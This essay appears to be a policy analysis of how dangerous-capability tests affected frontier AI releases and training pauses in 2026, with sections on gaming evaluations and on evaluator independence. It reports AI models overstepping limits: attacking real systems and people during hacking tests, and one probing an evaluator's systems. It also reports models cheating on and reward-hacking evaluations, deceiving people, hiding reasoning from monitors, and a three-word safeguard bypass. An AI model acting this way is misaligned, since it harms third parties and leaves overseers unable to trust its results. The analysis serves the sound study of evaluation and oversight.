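| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Hacking tests and expert assessments | OpenAI | OpenAI | Access narrowed, release delayed, some training stopped | OpenAI was also reacting to the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic's training pause, August 2026 | Attacks on real systems during tests | Outside evaluators | Anthropic | Some training stopped | Test scores played no part |
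| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No specific result | Nobody named | Anthropic | Training delayed | May not be a response to tests at all |

### Added safeguards in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections and, on the same day, released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them. The company applied one policy to both, so the difference in their test results probably explains the difference in safeguards. Anthropic later wrote that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place on its own at a reasonable cost, and that the policy had pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers.

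OpenAI's decision two months later is harder to judge. The company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" biological capability, and released it with extra safeguards. But according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already described its plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025, when its models were only approaching that level. A slightly lower score in July might therefore have changed little. OpenAI made those plans in response to the trend in earlier models, though, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work.

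Outside testing also led to changes in ChatGPT agent. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in the product. An attack that used them got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse on a weekly schedule, with access to tools the public didn't have. The fixes show that outside testing can change a product, but a one-day repair required little of OpenAI, and the flaws were in the product's security rather than dangerous abilities of the model.

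### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic made a more expensive decision in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, off the general market because of its hacking ability. Only organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software, could use it. About 200 firms had access by June, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's written policy didn't call for this. Hacking had never been a formal risk category in the policy, and Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, note that the February 2026 version removed even the references to it. The company presumably would have sold a model that was worse at hacking openly, as it did its other Claude models, so the decision passes the counterfactual test. It shows that a test result can change a release decision even when the policy sets no threshold, but also that the policy may have no threshold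 for the ability that worries the company most.

The restriction lasted less than three months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier believed no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but sends some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. SecurityBrief Asia's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders with some of those limits removed.

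Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behavior appeared only after this review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. The behavior occurred on long tasks that a one-day review was too short to reproduce.

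### What the government acted on in June

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for testing frontier models. Tillipman (2026) describes its terms in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*. Officials had until August 1 to develop a classified benchmark, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered". Developers could ask for a decision on their models, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days.

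The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order also doesn't settle what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree. Developers could apparently release the model anyway, though they would risk retaliation. Tillipman expects much of the pressure to take part to come from purchasing rules, since agencies can favor vendors that do.

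On June 12, without waiting for the benchmark, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone. The company said the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

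The evidence came from Amazon, which is also a major investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had written a report on a way around Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House. The Decoder reports that executives of other technology companies also raised concerns, and that the order came after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to Fortune (2026), another publication reported that officials also suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though the publication said it was unclear what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson told that publication that the White House hadn't raised the matter in its conversations with the company.

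People who had seen the report disagreed about how serious it was. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed it at Anthropic's request, wrote that the technique amounted to three words, "Fix this code" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it would get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026).

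Amazon's work was a safeguard test rather than a dangerous capability evaluation. Everyone already agreed that the underlying model was very good at hacking, and Amazon tested whether ordinary users could use that ability. The test wasn't part of an agreed procedure either. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal testing process and no threshold for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release.

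Still, the Commerce Department probably wouldn't have acted that week if Amazon's researchers had found nothing, so an outside test seems to have helped take two models off the market after their release. It is unclear how much of the decision the test explains, because the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company refused its contract terms. And if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, much the same finding had no consequences for OpenAI. GPT-5.5 may have been less dangerous, but the comparison suggests that the test result wasn't the only factor.

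Government testing had a clearer role in ending the ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The Commerce Department then relaxed the controls, and Fable returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials could hardly have defended that decision if CAISI had easily defeated the new classifier. But if CAISI also thought highly of the old safeguards, its tests provide little support for the original order.

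GPT-5.6 may be an example of outsiders delaying a model's general release. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, then limited the June 26 launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch. Nobody has published a test result that explains either decision, so the counterfactual test can't be applied. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* offers another explanation, that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Its author also objects to licensing at officials' discretion, and that objection would stand even if the government had good evidence.

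### OpenAI's handling of Astra

The best evidence that a dangerous capability test can halt work on a model comes from OpenAI. In early August 2026, after several days of in-house testing, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

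Further tests supported the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first.

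OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in during the same weeks, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down. Their effects can be partly separated, because Astra wasn't involved in the break-in and OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to that incident. OpenAI then required monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and of all evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

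After the test result on Astra, OpenAI went further and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. It also required its strictest security for all work with the model, and as of August 18 a significant number of workloads were still paused because they didn't meet that standard. GPT-5.6 Sol had been rated only "High", one level lower. With a lower rating, Astra would probably have faced fewer of these restrictions.

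Slowing work on Astra took real resources. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on its own model over hacking. OpenAI's framework required it, so the if-then commitment worked as intended. But OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted the threshold and decided when its safeguards were good enough. A White House official said the company told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

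### Training pauses after incidents

Anthropic also paused some training that summer, in response to incidents during testing rather than a score. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during outside cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that Mythos 5 had attacked real people. Across 122 test runs, the institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of those models' reinforcement learning.

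The testers meant to measure hacking skill, but the models' conduct alarmed Anthropic. The company would probably have paused even if Mythos 5 had solved fewer tasks while still attacking strangers, and it would have had little reason to pause if the model had solved every task and stayed within bounds. In effect, a capability test produced evidence about propensity, which changed the decision. The UK institute's role may not have been decisive, because Anthropic had already found the other three incidents in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure.

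Public pressure may have contributed too. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

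Developers also make smaller corrections that outsiders may learn about only months later, if at all. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. It disclosed both episodes in August, in its account of the incidents.

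### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Before any of these pauses, Anthropic had withdrawn the promise that most directly tied test results to stopping training or deployment. It had described its earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, released on February 24, 2026, removed that language. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections but turned many of its planned stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

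Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its biology tests had been too inconclusive to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. And it would eventually need some safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

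Anthropic's pledge to pause was weaker than it looked because it had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the clause began as a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy widened it, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already thought the company unlikely to pause. They still believe that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny that a candid risk report won't. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously.

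On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep, though they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. In the following months, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and paused training without the pledge. This shows that a company can act on bad news without a rule that forces it to, but nobody could have relied on Anthropic to do so. OpenAI's framework at least let outsiders predict that a Critical rating would slow Astra down.

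### The delay announced in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had. He says that no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects.

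Amodei doesn't name a test result that led to the delay, or one that would have allowed training to begin on time. The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, but he doesn't attribute the delay to that. More reassuring evidence about alignment might have made the delay unnecessary, but without a stated criterion, it doesn't count as a decision that a test changed.

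Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, since a company that delays can lose much of its lead while its competitors continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but proposes legislation to set its pace, which would also bind his competitors.

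### Which responses have occurred

Every kind of response has happened at least in part, but the ones that are expensive for developers have been brief. Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview generally, but within three months it sold a version of its successor with safeguards. OpenAI's training pauses lasted weeks and covered only some of its work. No developer is publicly known to have permanently abandoned a finished frontier model because of a dangerous capability test.

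In-house tests drove the best-documented decisions, so the ControlAI adviser's claim is wrong if it covers all testing, but it is close to right about outside evaluators. Outside evaluators have found flaws that companies fixed, and Amazon's report helped trigger a recall. However, there is no confirmed case of an outside evaluator's capability test stopping or delaying a model before its release. GPT-5.6 might turn out to be one if the government ever publishes its reasons.

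That may not happen soon. CAISI had reported completing more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, but Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing while they carried out the June order. The administration finalized its testing framework in August and kept that private too. Outside evaluators also need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. eWeek reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute access beforehand, weeks after the institute reported the Mythos 5 attacks, though the company said it was working to expand access.

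Almost all the well-documented cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers may have changed or shelved models after bad results without announcing it, or they may never have done so. The effect of reassuring results is even harder to assess. A reassuring result affected the decision only if the company would have held the model back after a worse one, and outsiders can't tell from the release whether it would have.

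## Teaching to the test

Once a test result can delay a release, a developer has a reason to care about the score itself as well as the capability it is meant to measure. A test that was accurate when nothing depended on the result may then become less accurate.

Social scientists described this problem long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. People now usually shorten this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." According to Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell set out in 1979, relying on a number for decisions also damages the activity the number was supposed to monitor. For example, teachers who are judged by exam results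 may end up teaching students how to pass the exam rather than the subject.

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and warned that fixed metrics invite both problems. They found that 170 mostly check for known kinds of harm with triggers chosen in advance. A developer could easily train for tests like these to improve its score.

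### How scores and abilities come apart

A developer can train a model on the test itself or on practice problems that closely resemble it. This often happens by accident, because benchmark questions circulate online and end up in training data. Researchers call this contamination. The model then does better on the test than on the work the test is supposed to represent.

A model can also learn to produce whatever the grader rewards. Automated graders usually check something simpler than what the testers care about. In a hacking test, for instance, the grader may check whether a server has crashed, while the testers want to know whether the model can exploit a particular flaw.

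Both of these usually raise scores, which is what developers want on the benchmarks they advertise to customers. When crossing a capability threshold would bring expensive safeguards or a delay, developers have an incentive to lower scores instead. A developer could keep its model just under the threshold by using weak prompts, allowing few attempts, or training the model to fail questions like those on the test. Unlike sandbagging by a model, this is done by the people preparing the test, much as Volkswagen's engineers lowered their cars' emissions during tests.

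A developer can lower both the score and the risk by removing dangerous virology from its training data, if doing so reduces the model's knowledge. Training the model only to fail the known questions lowers the score but leaves the risk the same. An evaluator can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

### A small model of gaming

Suppose a test score is the sum of a model's true ability and some amount of gaming, and that the two vary independently from one model to the next. On average, the share of a score difference that reflects real ability is then:

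real share = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of gaming)

Variance measures how widely something is spread. In an invented example, ability has a variance of 100 and gaming has a variance of 25. Ability therefore accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the variance in scores, so if one model beats another by 10 points, the best guess is that 8 of those points reflect ability. If the variance of gaming rises to 100, ability's share falls to 50% and the best guess falls to 5 points.

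These shares depend on how much gaming differs between developers. If every developer gained 10 points from gaming, comparisons between models would still be accurate, but every score would be 10 points off when measured against a fixed legal threshold.

Tying a law to the score is likely to widen the differences in how much developers game it. A developer that faces months of delay may put a lot of effort into changing its score, while a more scrupulous competitor puts in none. Gaming then accounts for a larger share of any difference between their scores.

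Gaming a dangerous capability test lowers the score instead of raising it, but the same formula applies. The assumption of independence is less realistic, though, because developers have the most to gain when their models are slightly over the threshold. If the threshold is 60, a model with a true level of 64 has to lose only 5 points to get under it, while a model at 90 has to lose more than 30. Scores would therefore be least reliable near the threshold, where accuracy matters most. With hundreds of models, a regulator might notice a suspicious cluster of scores just below 60, but there are too few frontier models for that.

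### Evidence from dangerous capability tests

No developer is publicly known to have lowered a dangerous capability score on purpose. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic shows that the motive exists, and some developers have made choices that lowered their models' scores, such as allowing only one attempt per task. But outsiders would have trouble telling deliberate under-scoring from careless elicitation, so the lack of a proven case isn't very reassuring.

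Bengio and colleagues report that many models may have been trained on data from the benchmarks used to test them, which can inflate their scores, and that most developers neither track nor disclose this. Their finding covers capability benchmarks in general, but hacking tests have the same weakness. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, voiced a similar suspicion to Axios, saying that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it.

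Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so a safety rule based on its score at least errs on the side of caution. But contamination also gives the developer an excuse to dismiss a high score as memorization, and outsiders who can't see the training data can't easily check that claim.

Models also find answers during the test. In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed the successful cases. On 40 challenges from Cybench, which draws on old hacking competitions, GPT-5 used a published solution three times and o3 once. On CVE-Bench, where a model must attack a server through a specific known flaw, at least five models got the required result another way. GPT-4o, for example, sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. CAISI found successful cheating fairly rare on most of its benchmarks,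 but attempts much more common.

By July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that there were five such models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules or attacking anything outside the task. An AI monitor reviewed each attempt but could miss some cases, so its counts are lower bounds. When asked about their cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

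AISI had accidentally made one of the tasks impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing its capability results, and believes no undetected cheating has inflated them. But these checks take time, which outside testers often lack.

Cheating can also leave testers without a usable result. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software setup. R&D World reports what this did to the estimate of Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate:

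| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

If a rule had required new safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, whether Sol needed them would have depended on the scoring method. None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success may credit the model with a skill it lacks. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. Time horizons measure general software skill rather than a specific danger, but automated AI research depends on similar skills. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol below the company's threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR's estimates are too uncertain to confirm or contradict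 that rating.

The results were similar inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report, published in May, assessed whether AI agents could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode. In MirrorCode, a model has to recreate a program without seeing its source code. METR used these results to assess a dangerous scenario, but the tasks were ordinary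 programming.

### Evidence from similar tests

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports the best experiment on grader-pleasing, although it did not involve dangerous capabilities. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

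A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later copy already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the big change came from making it believe the grader rewarded honesty. When the conflict was over harmless matters of coding style, models also sided with the grader more as training progressed, on average across 14 evaluations.

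A model like this could do well on an alignment test just by working out what the tester wants. On a dangerous capability test, a model that believes the grader rewards success will probably try hard, which helps evaluators elicit its capabilities, but one that believes the grader prefers a harmless model may hold back.

Rewarding cheating during training may also cause wider problems. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a large model on many tasks that it could complete by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), its cheating developed into more serious misbehavior.

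Some models cheat far more than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

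A spread this wide is the kind of problem the gaming model describes, although these results don't come from dangerous capability evaluations. If one model cheats in half its runs and another almost never does, a difference in their scores is weak evidence of a difference in ability unless testers catch the cheating. The low cheating rates at the top of Gray Swan's ranking suggest that developers can train models to cheat less, but publishing the ranking also gives developers a reason to train for a low cheating score.

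### Rules that already refer to benchmarks

The EU AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which models pose "systemic risk" and so need extra testing and safeguards. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on criteria that include benchmark results, the model's size and its number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it is an exception, and low benchmark scores would help that argument.

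This rule would be fairly hard to game. A developer can't reduce the compute it has already used by doing badly on a test, and the Commission doesn't have to rely on a single score. Developers also advertise high scores on general benchmarks, so they can't easily report low ones to officials. Biological weapons tests lack that check, since ordinary customers aren't looking for high scores on them.

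The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is easier to game. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a voluntary framework for complying with the EU's AI Act, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. The code lets a company do less testing, and in some cases skip independent outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks.

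A company could meet that condition by putting less effort into eliciting the new model's capabilities. It could also choose benchmarks on which the old model was close to the maximum, because even a much more capable successor couldn't score noticeably higher. The code sets other conditions, including that the company knows of no other difference between the models that would increase the risk. These conditions make abuse harder, but they depend largely on what the company knows and is willing to report.

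### Remedies and what they cost

Secret tests make it harder to train on the answers, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private. But secrecy doesn't fix a badly designed grader. Models at CAISI gamed a version of CVE-Bench that was not public and included some private tasks. Testers also reveal their questions when they run them on a developer's servers, so they have to keep producing new ones. New questions are expensive, especially if they require undisclosed software flaws, and testers must show that each set is as hard as the last for the scores to be comparable.

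Testers can make cheating harder by cutting off internet access, but real attackers have the internet, so the results may understate what the model can do. Rogero finds broad agreement that closing loopholes reduces cheating, but warns that models often look for another way to cheat when testers block one. Asking them not to cheat does little. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero cites, cheating stayed at 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and rose to 95% when it asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended.

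*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming problems after the fact, while extra hidden tests helped only slightly. But if developers use a monitor's verdicts to train models, the models may learn to hide their reasoning and keep cheating.

Outside test writers have less reason to want a particular score, but they usually need the developers' cooperation. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that companies could leave the project without anyone being told. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A government could guarantee testers access by law, but it would then have to pay the testers itself or find a way to make developers pay without letting them choose their testers.

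Inspectors could search a developer's training data for test questions, or for examples that teach a model to fail them. This is one of the few ways to find direct evidence of deliberate under-scoring. But inspectors would need access to closely guarded data, and a simple search would miss reworded questions. Requiring developers to keep records of contamination would be easier, but would rely more on their honesty.

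Penalties could discourage deliberate gaming, but contamination is often accidental and intent is hard to prove. Heavy fines for any contamination might also discourage developers from looking for it. A regulator could instead punish developers that fail to check or that hide what they find.

Lawmakers could also rely less on a single score by asking for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer would then have to reconcile its test results with its training records, the model's behavior in use and the views of outside experts, which is harder than lowering a test score by a few points. But officials need time and expertise to judge a safety case, and companies can fill one with vague claims. A rule could combine scores and safety cases by requiring safeguards whenever a score is above the threshold, without letting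 a low score alone exempt a model. Developers would then gain much less from scoring just under the threshold.

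## Testing as a source of unearned trust

A low score on a dangerous capability test can help a developer even when no rule depends on it, because it may reassure customers, journalists and lawmakers. Critics think the tests often reassure people more than the evidence justifies.

One complaint is safety-washing, which means using safety work to gain trust that the actual level of safety doesn't justify. For example, a company might advertise a model as "independently tested" when the testers had only an afternoon with it. The other is legitimation, which means that testing makes continued scaling look acceptable. This can happen even if nobody misleads anyone. Suppose an evaluator correctly reports that a new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and a legislator concludes that companies can safely keep training more powerful ones. More accurate claims would stop safety-washing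 but might do nothing about legitimation.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. The researchers combined each model's scores on standard capability benchmarks into one number, then measured how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, both had correlations of roughly 0.8 with general capability. A developer could therefore raise these "safety" scores by training a more capable model. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models tended to score as less safe because they knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

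Those correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, so they are out of date. The finding also has little bearing on dangerous capability evaluations, where more ability is a bad sign. Critics of these evaluations are more worried about what people conclude from the results.

### The legitimation argument

The ControlAI adviser who wrote that outside evaluations had never forced a company to do anything made a broader argument in the same LessWrong post. It has three stated premises:

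1. Evaluators depend on developers, who decide whether they get access to a model, when they get it and what they must keep confidential.
2. Evaluators share staff and social circles with developers, so they are less independent than they tell the public.
3. Evaluators rarely mention human extinction, and outsiders take their silence as neutral confirmation that the situation isn't urgent.

The argument also works only if some of these reassured outsiders would otherwise have pushed for strict limits on AI development, which the adviser mostly takes for granted. If none would have, evaluators might be compromised but would do little political harm.

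To support the claim about silence, the adviser searched for the word "extinction" on three evaluators' websites and found no results for the UK AI Security Institute, two for METR and one for Apollo Research. This is weak evidence, because evaluators can discuss the same danger in other words. METR's reviews of Anthropic are about catastrophic risk, and in September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, testified in writing to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents. Still, "catastrophic" can mean much less than everyone dying, and a legislator might not connect the word with extinction.

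A commenter on the post argued that someone who knows little about AI may become complacent on hearing that a particular model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe, and may later wish they had been pushed to take AI more seriously. The commenter thought it might therefore be more cooperative to share mainly alarming information, but admitted that this reasoning isn't a solid basis for decisions. An evaluator who followed it would soon lose credibility, because nobody could learn anything from an alarming report by someone who never publishes reassuring ones.

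### Alarming results

Leicht points out that even an alarming result can benefit a developer. A model that is very good at hacking is probably good at ordinary programming too, so a frightening score also advertises the product. Developers can encourage this by choosing which findings to feature at a model's release and which evaluators to give access. Evaluators also have reason to look for dramatic results, because these attract press coverage. According to Leicht, a model that misbehaves in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in half of them.

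Leicht also worries about what people learn when an alarming result has no consequences. If the result means that the model is seriously dangerous, releasing it is a scandal, and evaluators should be much more forceful in saying so. If it only shows where the technology is heading, the release may be fine, but the dramatic presentation gives skeptics a reason to discount the next warning. Evaluators rarely say which they mean. Leicht suggests that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". That would let outsiders check later whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

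Leicht wrote this when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, and the record since is mixed. OpenAI delayed Astra over its hacking ability, and a warning is hard to dismiss as advertising when the company gives up time and computing power because of it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market but released a model of the same class less than three months later. People who trusted the new safeguards could see this as a warning that had worked, but others probably saw another alarm that came to nothing.

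### Who funds and staffs the evaluators

METR has the closest working relationship with Anthropic of any outside evaluator, so it is a good test case for the claim that evaluators aren't independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay responds to a September 2026 proposal by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that each frontier company should give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

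Gyges begins with METR's social ties. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similarly close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

The financial ties are less direct. METR doesn't take cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR also grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from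 a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If that total includes the RAND money, the RAND money makes up about 14% of it. An organization could survive losing a donor of that size, so dependence on this one source looks like a smaller problem than the personal connections.

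Gyges' other objections would apply even if METR had no ties to Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also has no legal authority, so Anthropic can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results, whereas a bank can't opt out of government supervision. Gyges also calls the banking comparison a malicious lie meant to sabotage regulation, but the evidence in the essay shows only that the comparison is bad.

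Other evaluators have some of the same ties. According to the ControlAI adviser, Open Philanthropy also funded both Apollo Research and OpenAI, and two of Apollo's cofounders left for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, but it still needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

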